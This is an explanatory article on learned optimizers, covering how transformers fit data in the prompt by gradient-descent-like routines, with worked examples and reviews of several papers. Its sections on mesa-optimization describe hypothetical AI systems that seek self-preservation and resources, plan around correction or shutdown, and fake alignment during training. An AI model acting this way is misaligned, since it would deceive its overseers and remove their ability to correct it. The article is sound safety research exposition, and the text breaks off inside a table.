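# Learned optimizers that fit data in the prompt and learned optimizers with goals about the world

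## What are learned optimizers, and why does it matter what they optimize?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training is an optimization process in which a program searches for weights that give low error on some task. If the trained network runs a search of its own, it is a learned optimizer. Engineers did not write this inner search and may not know it exists. Researchers have found networks that run a simple inner search to fit a line to examples in their input. Since at least 2019, writers on AI safety have worried about networks whose inner search would choose actions based on their effects in the world.

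### Training, and learning without training

Most current networks learn by gradient descent, and a toy case is enough to show how it works. Suppose that a model has a single weight w and predicts y = w·x, and that the training data consist of three pairs: 1 goes with 3, 2 goes with 6, 4 goes with 12. A loss function measures how badly the model does. For data like these the usual choice is squared error,

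L(w) = (1/2N) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of pairs. If w starts at 0, the loss is 31.5. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes, which for these pairs works out at 7(w − 3). Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of that slope from w, and the multiple goes by the name of learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves from 0 to 2.1, then to 2.73, then to about 2.92, and so closes in on 3, the value that fits all three pairs exactly.

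GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion weights, while the toy model has one. The training procedure is broadly the same. GPT-3's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). After training, developers ordinarily keep the weights fixed and use the model by running forward passes, in which each layer of the network transforms the input in turn until the last one produces a prediction.

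Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, found that GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt, the text that a user supplies, without any change to its weights. They put worked examples of the task in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, followed by one unfinished case. On most tasks, the model did better with more examples. They called this ability in-context learning and described it as happening within the forward pass. They took no position on whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one from its training.

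The three pairs from the toy case will serve as a prompt:

> Input: 1, Output: 3. Input: 2, Output: 6. Input: 4, Output: 12. Input: 5, Output:

A good continuation is 15. The prompt does not state the rule, so the network has to get it from the pairs.

Language models can do considerably harder versions of this. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) gave a range of models 50 solved examples in the prompt and asked for the answer to the fifty-first. In one test, each example had three input numbers, only one of which affected the answer. Over 100 random versions of the problem, Claude 3 Opus was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.12 for linear regression, the standard statistical method for this task, and 5.32 for random forest, a popular general-purpose method. GPT-4 was off by 2.26, so skill varied a good deal between models, but all the language models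 beat crude rules such as answering with the average of the previous outputs.

Scores like these show that a model can do the task, but not how. Asking the model doesn't help much either, because Vacareanu and colleagues found that models' explanations sometimes didn't match the numbers they gave.

The network may do the line-fitting itself. A quantity inside it that exists only while it processes this prompt would play the part of w, and successive layers would move that quantity from 0 towards 3 because doing so lowers the squared error on the pairs in the prompt. A routine of this kind is called an in-context optimizer, meaning that it lowers a loss on data in the prompt, during the forward pass, with all weights fixed. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues reported such routines in small transformers, the type of network behind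 current language models. They traced the routines to attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate the items in its input to one another.

They had trained those networks directly on regression problems, so the networks perhaps unsurprisingly learned to do regression. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) instead trained transformers only to predict the next item in artificial sequences of numbers. They again found evidence of a fitting routine, this time as a by-product of learning to predict.

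### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimization" and most of the subject's vocabulary. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies or the like) for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents.

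A system counts as an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible options for good ones. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well because a designer searched through possible caps for a good one. The cap itself doesn't search, so it is a product of optimization but not an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues put most image classifiers in the same category, because gradient descent has tuned them to make few errors but they generally don't run a search when they label a picture.

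A trained network may involve two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, usually gradient descent, and its criterion is the base objective, such as a low loss on the training data. If the network that training produces also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion for that search is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level down instead of one level up.) The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent somewhere among its weights.

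On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger explained why he defines optimizers by their internal workings, even though these are hard to inspect. Two networks can behave identically throughout training, even if one searches for ways to meet an objective and the other follows rules of thumb it has learned. They may then behave differently in unfamiliar situations. People worry about behaviour outside training, and observing a network during training can't show which kind it is.

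Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether a given model meets this definition, because networks are hard to interpret and nobody has a general and precise account of what an optimizer is. Researchers also disagree about whether "optimization" should cover both fitting a line to data in a prompt and planning.

### The two worries

Hubinger and colleagues raised two concerns. One is unintended optimization. Programmers may want a good predictor or game player and get a network that runs a powerful search. Such a network might take extreme actions to maximize its mesa-objective, well outside what its makers had in mind. Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about objectives and search procedures that carry over to the real world.

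The other worry is optimization for the wrong objective, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the inner alignment problem. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective comes from training, which keeps whatever internal criterion happens to produce good scores on the training data. Several different criteria may do that equally well. The paper's example is a network that learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the network may go to a red object instead of a door, navigating as competently as before. After training, the base objective affects what the network does only through the weights it helped shape.

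The paper's other example is evolution, which it offers only as an analogy. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and in humans it produced brains that search for ways to get what people want. People often want things other than passing on their genes, and some decide not to have children.

All this was conjecture in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues said that machine learning systems at the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and they thought that inducing mesa-optimization would probably require an artificial setup. The small transformers of 2022 and 2023 were artificial setups in that their data were synthetic. Still, if the interpretation of those experiments is right, both worries have come true in the laboratory under a literal reading of the definitions, without causing any harm.

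The networks of 2023 learned an optimizer that their training objective did not specify. Its mesa-objective also differed from the base objective. The inner optimizer reduces error on items already in the prompt, whereas training reduced error on the items to come, across all sequences. Reducing the first error usually reduces the second too. But if one of the pairs in the number prompt contains a typing error, a least-squares fitter will shift its line towards the mistake, and the only harm will be a worse answer.

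### Goals about the world

Safety researchers fear a different kind of learned optimizer, the world-directed optimizer, which selects outputs by their predicted effects on the world. Many sources call such a system a "consequentialist". For example, one might run a delivery company's operations with a mesa-objective that amounts to "as many parcels delivered as possible, from now on". Its search compares plans by how many deliveries it expects from each. A plan under which the operators switch the system off next week scores badly, because the system delivers nothing when it is off. Plans that bring in more lorries, money or computing power score well.

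Staying switched on and gaining resources are instrumental subgoals, which an optimizer seeks because they help with its final goal. They help about as much whether the final goal is to cure a disease or to collect stamps, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such goals convergent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives self-preservation, cognitive enhancement and resource acquisition as the usual examples. A sufficiently capable search finds these subgoals without a programmer adding them, given a good enough model of the world and a goal that extends far enough into the future for them to be useful.

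This makes the second worry serious. Developers normally correct a faulty system or turn it off. A world-directed optimizer with the wrong objective would plan around a correction, because being corrected would lower its score on that objective. In the extreme case, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, a network behaves well during training so that training won't change its objective. Better search makes the problem worse because it finds more effective ways to avoid correction.

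The learned optimizer that fits a line to the numbers in the prompt compares candidate lines. Its candidates don't include plans to obtain more computers, and it stops running when the forward pass ends.

### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler argues that convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation, go with final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future, and that useful AI has little need of such final goals. His model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), replaces the single general agent with a large collection of services. Some of these services develop new ones, so the collection as a whole can take on any task. The safety researcher Rohin Shah, in his summary of the report, describes a service as an AI system that delivers bounded results for a task, using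 bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a superb translator may need to know a great deal of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job takes in one text and ends with another. The safety case depends on these bounds, because a system that has one text to translate with fixed resources gains nothing by securing its own survival into next year. Drexler argues that pursuing such subgoals would only make it worse at its job.

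However, we cannot tell from the bounds on a task what algorithm a network uses to carry it out. Hubinger and colleagues noted that a mesa-optimizer could arise in a CAIS service that performs a final task, or in one further up the chain that builds other services. They also suggested that keeping each system to a narrow range of tasks, as CAIS does, might lead to fewer mesa-optimizers, because they expected learned search to help most when training contains many distinct problems that need distinct solutions.

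Both camps can cite regression fitters as evidence, and two questions remain open. The first is whether a regression fitter inside a network carries the risk described in the 2019 paper or has little in common with that paper's learned optimizers beyond the name. The answer depends partly on whether the fitter is retargetable, meaning that the same search could pursue a different objective if the objective were swapped. The second is whether regression fitters weaken or strengthen the case for services. They might weaken it because they show that optimization can appear, without anyone asking for it, inside a system with a plain prediction task. They might strengthen it because they are optimizers that work on the data they are given and then stop.

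## How can a network with fixed weights run gradient descent on its prompt?

A network with fixed weights can use the examples in its prompt to compute the answer that gradient descent would reach. For a line fitted by squared error, this computation is short. In 2022, two groups working in parallel showed that transformers can do this. The simpler of their two constructions, by von Oswald and colleagues, needs a single attention layer with one standard operation left out.

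### One gradient step as a sum over examples

Take a prompt with two solved pairs, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the test input 3. The rule is doubling, so the right answer is 6. The model is again w·x, and its loss L is the same squared error as before, now taken over the n pairs in the prompt. The gradient is the error on each pair times that pair's input, averaged over the pairs:

dL/dw = (1/n) · Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ.

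For these two pairs, the gradient is 2.5(w − 2). With a learning rate η of 0.2, each step halves the distance between w and 2. The weight goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, and the prediction for the test input goes from 0 to 3 to 4.5, getting closer to 6 with further steps. With η = 0.4, the first step brings w to 2 and the prediction to 6. With η above 0.8, each step overshoots 2 and leaves w further from it than before.

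Now suppose that descent starts at w = 0 and takes only one step. At w = 0 the model predicts 0 for everything, so the error on each pair is just −yᵢ, and the step moves w to (η/n) · Σ yᵢxᵢ. Multiplying by the test input gives the new prediction:

prediction = (η/n) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x_test).

The weight w no longer appears in the formula. The prediction is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted in proportion to the product of its input and the test input. With η = 0.2, the sum is 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3, the same as before. If each input is a vector (a list of numbers), the same formula applies, and xᵢ · x_test becomes a dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is large when two vectors point in similar directions.

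### From the sum to an attention layer

Attention computes sums of this kind. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and an attention layer multiplies each vector by three matrices of fixed weights to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token in the context, multiplies each token's value by the corresponding dot product, and sums the results. It then multiplies the sum by another matrix, the projection, and adds the result to the token's vector. Standard attention also puts the dot products through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The construction uses linear attention, which omits the softmax, and needs no other simplification.

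Von Oswald and colleagues put each solved pair into a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the test input into a token with an empty output slot, (x_test, 0). They chose key and query matrices that copy the input part of a token and discard the output part, so the dot product of a key and a query is xᵢ · xⱼ. Their value matrix produces the current error on the pair, which is −yᵢ when descent starts from zero, and their projection matrix multiplies by η/n. The layer therefore subtracts (η/n) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · xⱼ) from the output slot of every token j. The test token's output slot then holds the negative of the prediction, and a final output matrix can flip the sign.

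Several such layers in a row, all with the same weights and η = 0.2, process the toy prompt as follows.

| Stage | First pair | Second pair | Test token | Implied w | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 1 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| After layer 3 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 1.75 | 5.25 |

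The layer updates the example tokens as well as the test token. After the first layer, the slot that held 4 holds 2, which is the part of the output that w = 1 does not yet explain. Fitting these leftovers from zero comes to the same thing as continuing the descent from w = 1, so the second layer can repeat the operation of the first and take the second step. (The construction keeps the test token out of the sum, because its output slot holds a prediction and not data.)

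The example tokens are the data. The transformer's own weights hold the procedure, the learning rate and the starting point, and they stay the same for every prompt. No part of the network stores the fitted weight w as a number; it is only implied by how far the output slots have moved. The layer also never calculates the loss, since the matrices have only the gradient of the squared error built in. A user can make the layer fit a different line by supplying different pairs, but making it minimize a different kind of error would require changing the matrices. The layer is therefore a borderline case under a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the system to explicitly represent its objective.

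The 2022 paper builds on older ideas, which it cites. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with "fast weights", temporary weights that change with the input. In 2021, Schlag and colleagues showed that linear attention is equivalent to such networks.

### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks. Each task had its own random linear rule, ten solved pairs and one test input. Each input was ten numbers, and each output was one number. The training loss was the squared error on the test input. They drew new tasks at every training step, so the layer could not do well by storing any particular rule.

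They then found the learning rate that best suited the hand-built layer and compared that layer with the trained one on 10,000 new tasks. The two layers gave nearly identical predictions. They had also implicitly fitted nearly identical lines, which the researchers recovered by measuring how each prediction changed with the test input. Since different algorithms can produce similar outputs, the researchers also compared the weights. After correcting for a scale factor that doesn't affect the output, they could see by eye that the trained matrices closely matched the hand-built ones. Averaging the two sets of weights produced a layer with the same loss as either.

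To my mind the paper's strongest evidence is about failure.

The training inputs all lay between −1 and 1. On larger inputs, the trained layer and one step of gradient descent with the same learning rate did equally badly. The toy prompt shows why. If the pairs become (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule is still doubling, but the gradient is now 10(w − 2), and a step with η = 0.2 takes w from 0 to 4, as far from the right value as it started. A layer that had learned an unrelated way of doing regression would have no particular reason to be wrong by the same amount. The researchers also applied the layer repeatedly to its own output, although it had not been trained to do this. Both the layer and gradient descent diverged quickly. When the researchers cut every update to three quarters of its size, both reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

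Networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. With more than one weight, the loss can be much steeper in some directions than in others, and plain gradient descent needs a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction, which slows progress in the rest. The trained networks matched a variant that the paper calls GD++, in which each layer also transforms the inputs to even out the steepness. A direction with steepness λ ends up with λ(1 − γλ)², where γ is an extra adjustable number. If two directions have steepness 10 and 1, then γ = 0.05 changes these to 2.5 and about 0.9, so a single learning rate works much better for both. A network that used the same layer twice matched GD++ in its weights as well as its predictions. For a network with five different layers, the predictions still agreed almost perfectly on familiar data, but the agreement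 weakened far outside the training range, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer worked.

This account applies to linear attention. Standard attention, which uses a softmax, matches gradient descent less closely. A single softmax attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) could not reproduce a gradient step. Two heads came much closer because the second can cancel most of the distortion from the softmax, and the trained weights showed this cancellation. Layer normalization, another standard component, also made the match worse.

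Ordinary prompts do not pack each input and its output into one token, so von Oswald and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on alternating input and output tokens. It matched only one step of gradient descent, apparently because the first layer copies each output into the token of its input and the second layer does the fitting. In another experiment, they tested whether a transformer could fit curves by putting a small feed-forward network in front of the attention layer. Transformers normally contain such networks, which process each token separately and can turn an input into a set of features on which a straight-line fit works. The model fitted sine waves from ten points each, and it behaved much like a control in which the researchers had fixed the attention weights to match their construction.

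### The theorems of Akyürek and colleagues

The other 2022 construction uses complete transformer layers, including the softmax. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) first showed that a single layer can perform any one of four operations: copying numbers from one token to another, multiplying, dividing, and taking weighted sums. They then wrote learning algorithms as short programs made of these operations.

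Their first theorem is that, for inputs made up of d numbers, a transformer's weights can be set so that it makes the prediction that follows from one gradient step on one example in the prompt. This takes a constant number of layers and token vectors whose size grows in proportion to d. More steps need proportionally more layers. The loss is squared error plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights, as in ridge regression. In the toy prompt, the penalty lowers the best weight from 2 to 10/(5 + λ), which is about 1.67 when λ = 1.

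The second theorem uses the exact solution to ridge regression instead of gradient descent. Computing that solution directly requires inverting a matrix, which is awkward for a transformer. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a result from 1950, updates the inverse for one added example without starting again. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a constant number of layers can carry out one such update, though this requires token vectors whose size grows with d². A transformer could therefore fit a line in at least two quite different ways, and we can't tell which one it uses just from how well it fits.

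Their experiments support this. They trained standard transformers on prompts of up to 40 pairs and compared the models' predictions with those of textbook methods. On data without noise, a 16-layer model agreed closely with ordinary least squares, which gives the exact best fit, and much less with a single gradient step or with averaging the nearest examples. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was still poor. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. When they added noise to the outputs, the predictions matched ridge regression with the penalty that is statistically best for that amount of noise.

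They also trained probes, which are small models that read some quantity from a network's internal values. The probes could recover Σ yᵢxᵢ, the sum in the one-step formula, from around the seventh layer, and the fitted weights from around the twelfth. Either algorithm would compute them in this order. But the probes had to be nonlinear to work well, whereas both constructions store these quantities linearly, so the trained networks were not copies of the constructions. Von Oswald and colleagues noted that it is unclear whether training ever produces the particular weights used in the other group's first theorem.

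### Fitting a sequence to itself

Language models train by predicting the next token rather than by solving ready-made regression problems, and the 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues extended the construction to that case. Given the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, for example, a fitting algorithm can form the neighbouring pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8), find the multiplier that best turns each item into the next, and apply it to 8 to get 16. In the paper's sequences, the items are vectors and the multiplier is a matrix, with some noise added. Each sequence has a new random matrix, so here too a network cannot succeed by memorizing one.

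At time t, the loss inside the prompt adds up the squared errors on all neighbouring pairs so far:

L_t(Φ) = Σ ½‖s_{k+1} − Φ·s_k‖², for k from 1 to t − 1,

where s_k is the k-th item and Φ is the fitted matrix, which plays the part of w. The paper's first proposition gives weights with which one linear attention layer takes a gradient step on this loss, for every position in the sequence at once. It assumes that each token already contains both the current item and the previous one.

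Trained transformers produced such tokens on their own. When each input token held a single item, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The researchers interpret this as the network building a training set from the prompt, which later layers can then fit. When the items revealed only part of the underlying state, good predictions needed a longer history, and the first layer gathered more past items into each token.

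The evidence for the fitting is strongest in the simplest networks. A single linear attention layer, trained only on next-token prediction, implemented the one-step construction almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 weights in each head with an expression that has 16 adjustable numbers, and the network performed almost as well. That expression was hard to interpret, so for deep networks they had to rely on probes and comparisons of error.

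Repeating the one-step layer does not work well here, because each position can use only the items before it, which biases the later steps. The paper's second proposition instead uses most of the layers to transform the inputs, evening out the steepness of the loss as in GD++, so that a single gradient step at the end comes close to the exact ridge solution. As context length grew, the prediction error of complete three-layer and seven-layer transformers with softmax attention fell almost exactly as this algorithm's did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the agreement more impressive. Still, two near-optimal methods will have similar error curves, and researchers have proposed other accounts of what trained models do.

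In a side experiment, Von Oswald and colleagues gave these sequence predictors regression prompts in which inputs and outputs alternated. The predictions improved as the prompt grew longer but stayed worse than they should have been, because the predictors paired every item with the next. In the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) are real examples, but this pairing also produces (2, 2) and (4, 3), which are not. The best multiplier for all four pairs is 1.04, so the prediction for the test input 3 is about 3.1 instead of 6. (The effect is much smaller for the paper's random vectors than for a handful of small positive numbers.) The researchers reduced the problem by training one special separator token to insert between examples, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The inner routine still worked properly, but it minimized the error on neighbouring items, an objective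 that suited its training and did not quite match the new task.

### From fitting lines to choosing classes

Next-token prediction also differs from these experiments in that it is a classification task, where the model chooses among a fixed set of tokens instead of outputting a number. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the right answer. The 2022 paper left this case open. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) worked it out for a single layer in *Softmax > Linear*, using multinomial logistic regression.

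In this model each class gets a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With all the fitted weights at zero, every one of C classes has probability 1/C. The gradient for each example then depends on the difference between 1/C and the true label, where the label is a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The 1/C part adds the same amount to the score of every class, and a softmax ignores any amount that all its inputs share. So it cancels, and after one gradient step the model predicts

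softmax( (η/n) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x_test) ).

The sum inside the brackets is the same as in regression, and the same linear attention layer can compute it. Suppose the prompt labels the input 1 as class A and the input −1 as class B, and the test input is 0.5. With η = 4, the scores are 1 for A and −1 for B, so the model gives A a probability of about 88%.

Softmax attention replaces the dot product in this step with a measure of closeness that falls off smoothly with distance, so examples near the test input have the most influence. This is equivalent to a gradient step on a much richer set of features than the raw inputs, which is called kernel gradient descent. Softmax attention also makes the learning rate smaller when many examples in the prompt lie close to the test input.

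Dragutinović and colleagues trained both kinds of layer on a task with five classes and 100 labelled points in each prompt. The linear layer converged on the gradient step. The softmax layer came very close to the kernel version in most runs, but in some runs it instead learned to give most weight to the examples furthest from the test input and rule out their classes. When the softmax layer used the kernel step, it clearly outperformed the linear one. Further comparisons suggested that this was mainly because training could adjust how quickly closeness falls off with distance, and that the adaptive learning rate kept the layer from being overconfident on hard prompts.

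A single step of this kind, starting from zero, uses the same arithmetic as kernel smoothing, so one could reasonably question whether to call it gradient descent. Kernel smoothing, which statisticians have used since the 1960s, predicts a label by combining the examples' labels, with more weight on nearby examples. Von Oswald and colleagues noticed the overlap in 2022 and replied that the kernel smoothing description fits only a single layer, since several layers can revise the fit step by step. Their experiments with trained networks support this for regression.

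The two-layer and five-layer networks fitted better than any single step could, as repeated steps would. The question is still open for classification, because a second step is harder. After the first step, the probabilities are no longer equal, so the cancellation no longer occurs and the network has to compute a separate softmax for every example. Dragutinović and colleagues left networks with several layers to future work.

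### Solvers that engineers build in

In all of these experiments, training had to discover the fitting routine. By 2025, engineers were also building such routines into language models. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that several recent alternatives to standard attention, including Mamba2 and DeltaNet, perform the equivalent of one small learning step on a loss each time a new token arrives. The paper's own design instead finds the best fit to the whole context at every token.

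The toy prompt shows the difference. Linear attention computes Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is 10, and multiplies it by the test input and by a fixed learning rate. The layer in MesaNet also keeps track of Σ xᵢ², which is 5, and divides by it: 10 ÷ 5 × 3 = 6. The learning rate of 0.4 that reached 6 in one step was no accident, because it equals n/Σ xᵢ² for that prompt. Another prompt would call for another rate, and a linear attention layer has to make do with one for all of them. With vectors, the division becomes a system of linear equations,

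output = G · (H + Λ)⁻¹ · q,

where G is the sum of products of values and keys, H is the sum of products of keys with themselves, q is the current query and Λ is a small penalty that keeps the solution stable. The layer solves the system with the conjugate gradient method, a standard iterative algorithm from the 1950s. It can also give older tokens less weight in the fit. The 2023 paper had already proposed a layer of this type, but that version had to process tokens one after another, which made training about ten times slower at 400 million weights.

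Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to one billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text and compared them with other models of the same size and training data. The largest MesaNet predicted the next token about as well as a transformer on average, doing better early in a text and worse later on. It scored 41.8% on recalling facts from the prompt, against 52.3% for the transformer, but did better at unscrambling words from 100 examples (10.1% against 7.0%). These models are small by current standards, and the design requires extra computation, though a stopping rule reduces the amount. The solver always ran for 30 iterations in training, but afterwards it could stop once its answer was accurate enough, which took about nine iterations on average and did not hurt performance.

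In MesaNet, engineers supplied the solver and the squared-error form of the loss, while training determined the keys and values, which define the regression problem each attention head solves. These problems differed widely between heads. Because the solver is built in, we know without using probes that a MesaNet optimizes during the forward pass, where it does so, and when it stops. But it is as hard to tell what a given head is fitting, in terms of the text, as it is in an ordinary transformer.

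## Do trained models really work this way?

Mathematicians have proved that a transformer can run gradient descent on its prompt. Small transformers trained on regression do fit the data in stages, although deeper ones progress faster than plain gradient descent would. The claim that large language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent has much weaker support.

### What the best possible weights do

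Theorems about optimal weights come closer to explaining what training produces than the constructions do. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) that a single layer of linear attention minimizes its loss on regression tasks by implementing one step of gradient descent. This helps explain why the trained layer in the 2022 experiments matched the hand-built one so closely.

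The optimum can differ from textbook gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that the best layer multiplies the gradient by a learned matrix, which reflects how the inputs typically vary. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis, studied two linear layers that share the same weights and work on inputs of two numbers each. There, the best matrix rescales the gradient, and also rotates it when the prompt has 15 or more examples.

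### Small transformers outpace gradient descent

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, and this tells them how far to move. The toy prompt with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) shows how much difference this makes. Its best weight is 10/S, where S = Σxᵢ² = 5, and the hard part is the division. A second-order algorithm called Iterative Newton's Method approximates 1/S using only multiplication and subtraction. It takes a guess M and replaces it with

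2M − M·S·M.

The guesses start at M = 0.1 and then go to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, approaching 0.2. Multiplying each guess by 10 gives the fitted weight. Each iteration squares the fraction of the error that remains, whereas a gradient step with η = 0.2 halves it.

| Newton iterations | Fitted weight | Error left, as a share of the error at w = 0 | Gradient steps needed to get as close |
|---|---|---|---|
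| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.875 | 1/16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.992 | 1/256 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.99997 | 1/65,536 | 16 |

When the inputs are vectors, S is a matrix and the same formula approximates its inverse.

In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested which column of this table a trained transformer resembles. Their main model had 12 layers with ordinary softmax attention, and they trained it on prompts of up to 40 examples, each with 20 input numbers. They measured what the network could predict after each layer by freezing it and retraining only the final readout. The predictions improved from layer to layer.

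To compare a layer with an algorithm, Fu and colleagues listed the model's errors on each prompt after one example, two examples and so on, and made the same list for Newton's method after a given number of iterations. The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if they are proportional and around 0 if they are unrelated. For each layer, they found the number of iterations that gave the highest similarity. If the transformer and the algorithm converge at the same rate, that number of iterations should rise in a straight line with depth.

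Between layers 3 and 9, the number of Newton iterations that matched the model's predictions rose by about three per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. A second measure, which compared the fitted weights implied by the predictions, showed the same trends. In the last few layers, the predictions were essentially those of ordinary least squares, to which Newton's method also converges.

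The researchers also tried data that gradient descent handles badly, with 100 times as much variance in half the input directions as in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer matched Newton's method at 21 iterations, the same number as on the easier data.

The evidence concerns the rate of convergence and doesn't identify the exact algorithm. The transformer's progress also tracked that of BFGS, another method that estimates curvature, linearly, so Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but that construction performs one iteration per layer and the trained layers managed about three, so training had not found the same construction. The results also conflict less than they appear to with the earlier papers by von Oswald and colleagues,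 because GD++, the variant that matched their deeper networks, also corrects for curvature. Fu and colleagues note that Vladymyrov and colleagues later found, in 2024, a variant of gradient descent that reaches second-order speed by approximating the inverse implicitly.

Whether the routine is closer to gradient descent or to Newton's method matters little for safety. Both search the same set of lines for the one with the least squared error on the examples in the prompt, though Newton's method searches more efficiently. The difference matters more for detecting learned optimizers, because a tool that looked only for plain gradient steps could miss a network like this one.

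The architecture matters too. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads its input in order and has a fixed-size memory, in the same way. It made much larger errors than the transformer, did better on recent examples than on early ones, and did not improve from layer to layer. They suggest that an LSTM has to learn from examples more or less as they arrive, whereas attention gives a transformer access to all of them at every layer.

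### When the task changes halfway through

Bai and colleagues proved in 2023 that a single transformer can, in principle, choose between fitting methods based on statistics of the prompt. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested how small trained transformers respond when the examples in a prompt switch abruptly from a linear function to a quadratic one, or the reverse. The model then had to predict a new point on the second function. They varied the number of examples on each side of the switch from 0 to 20 and ran 1,000 trials for every combination.

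Predictions generally got worse with more examples before the switch and improved with more examples after it, though each additional one after it helped less. Models that had trained first on linear and then only on quadratic functions recovered fastest when the prompt switched to a quadratic function, but they did much worse when it switched to a linear one, apparently because they had partly forgotten linear functions. Models that had trained on both kinds in random order recovered least. None of the models had seen a switch within a prompt during training.

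A routine that fits one curve to all the examples in the prompt would also get stuck in this way, because it would keep using the early ones. So would other methods, and Rød and colleagues left a comparison with standard regression formulas to future work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm the models use. It does show that the inner routine can keep relying on an assumption from training, that each prompt contains a single function, after that assumption no longer holds in the prompt. Rød and colleagues warn against reading the results as a measurement of large language models.

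### The claim about GPT

The best-known argument that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. It starts from the attention sum for the final question in a prompt. Some terms in this sum come from the question's own tokens and some from the solved examples. If we leave out the softmax, we can write the layer's output as

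(W₀ + ΔW)·q, with ΔW = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ,

where q is the query, W₀ is the matrix that the layer would apply without any examples, and vᵢ and kᵢ are the values and keys of the example tokens. Gradient descent on a linear layer also adds a sum of products to a weight matrix, with error signals in place of the vᵢ and inputs in place of the kᵢ. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as implicit finetuning. (Finetuning is further training of a finished model, which does change its weights.)

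The algebra is right, but it shows very little because it applies to every linear attention layer, including one with random weights. For ΔW to be a gradient step, the vᵢ would have to be errors, meaning derivatives of some loss. In the regression constructions they are, because the value matrix computes the error on each pair. Dai and colleagues do not identify a loss for which GPT's values are the errors. They also acknowledge that standard attention, which uses a softmax, may work in a more complicated way.

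Their experiments are more informative. The researchers used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They tested each model with up to 32 solved examples in its prompt, then compared it in several ways with a version trained on the same examples and tested without them in the prompt.

| What they compared | 1.3 billion weights | 2.7 billion weights | Score for random changes |
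|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by finetuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | not given |
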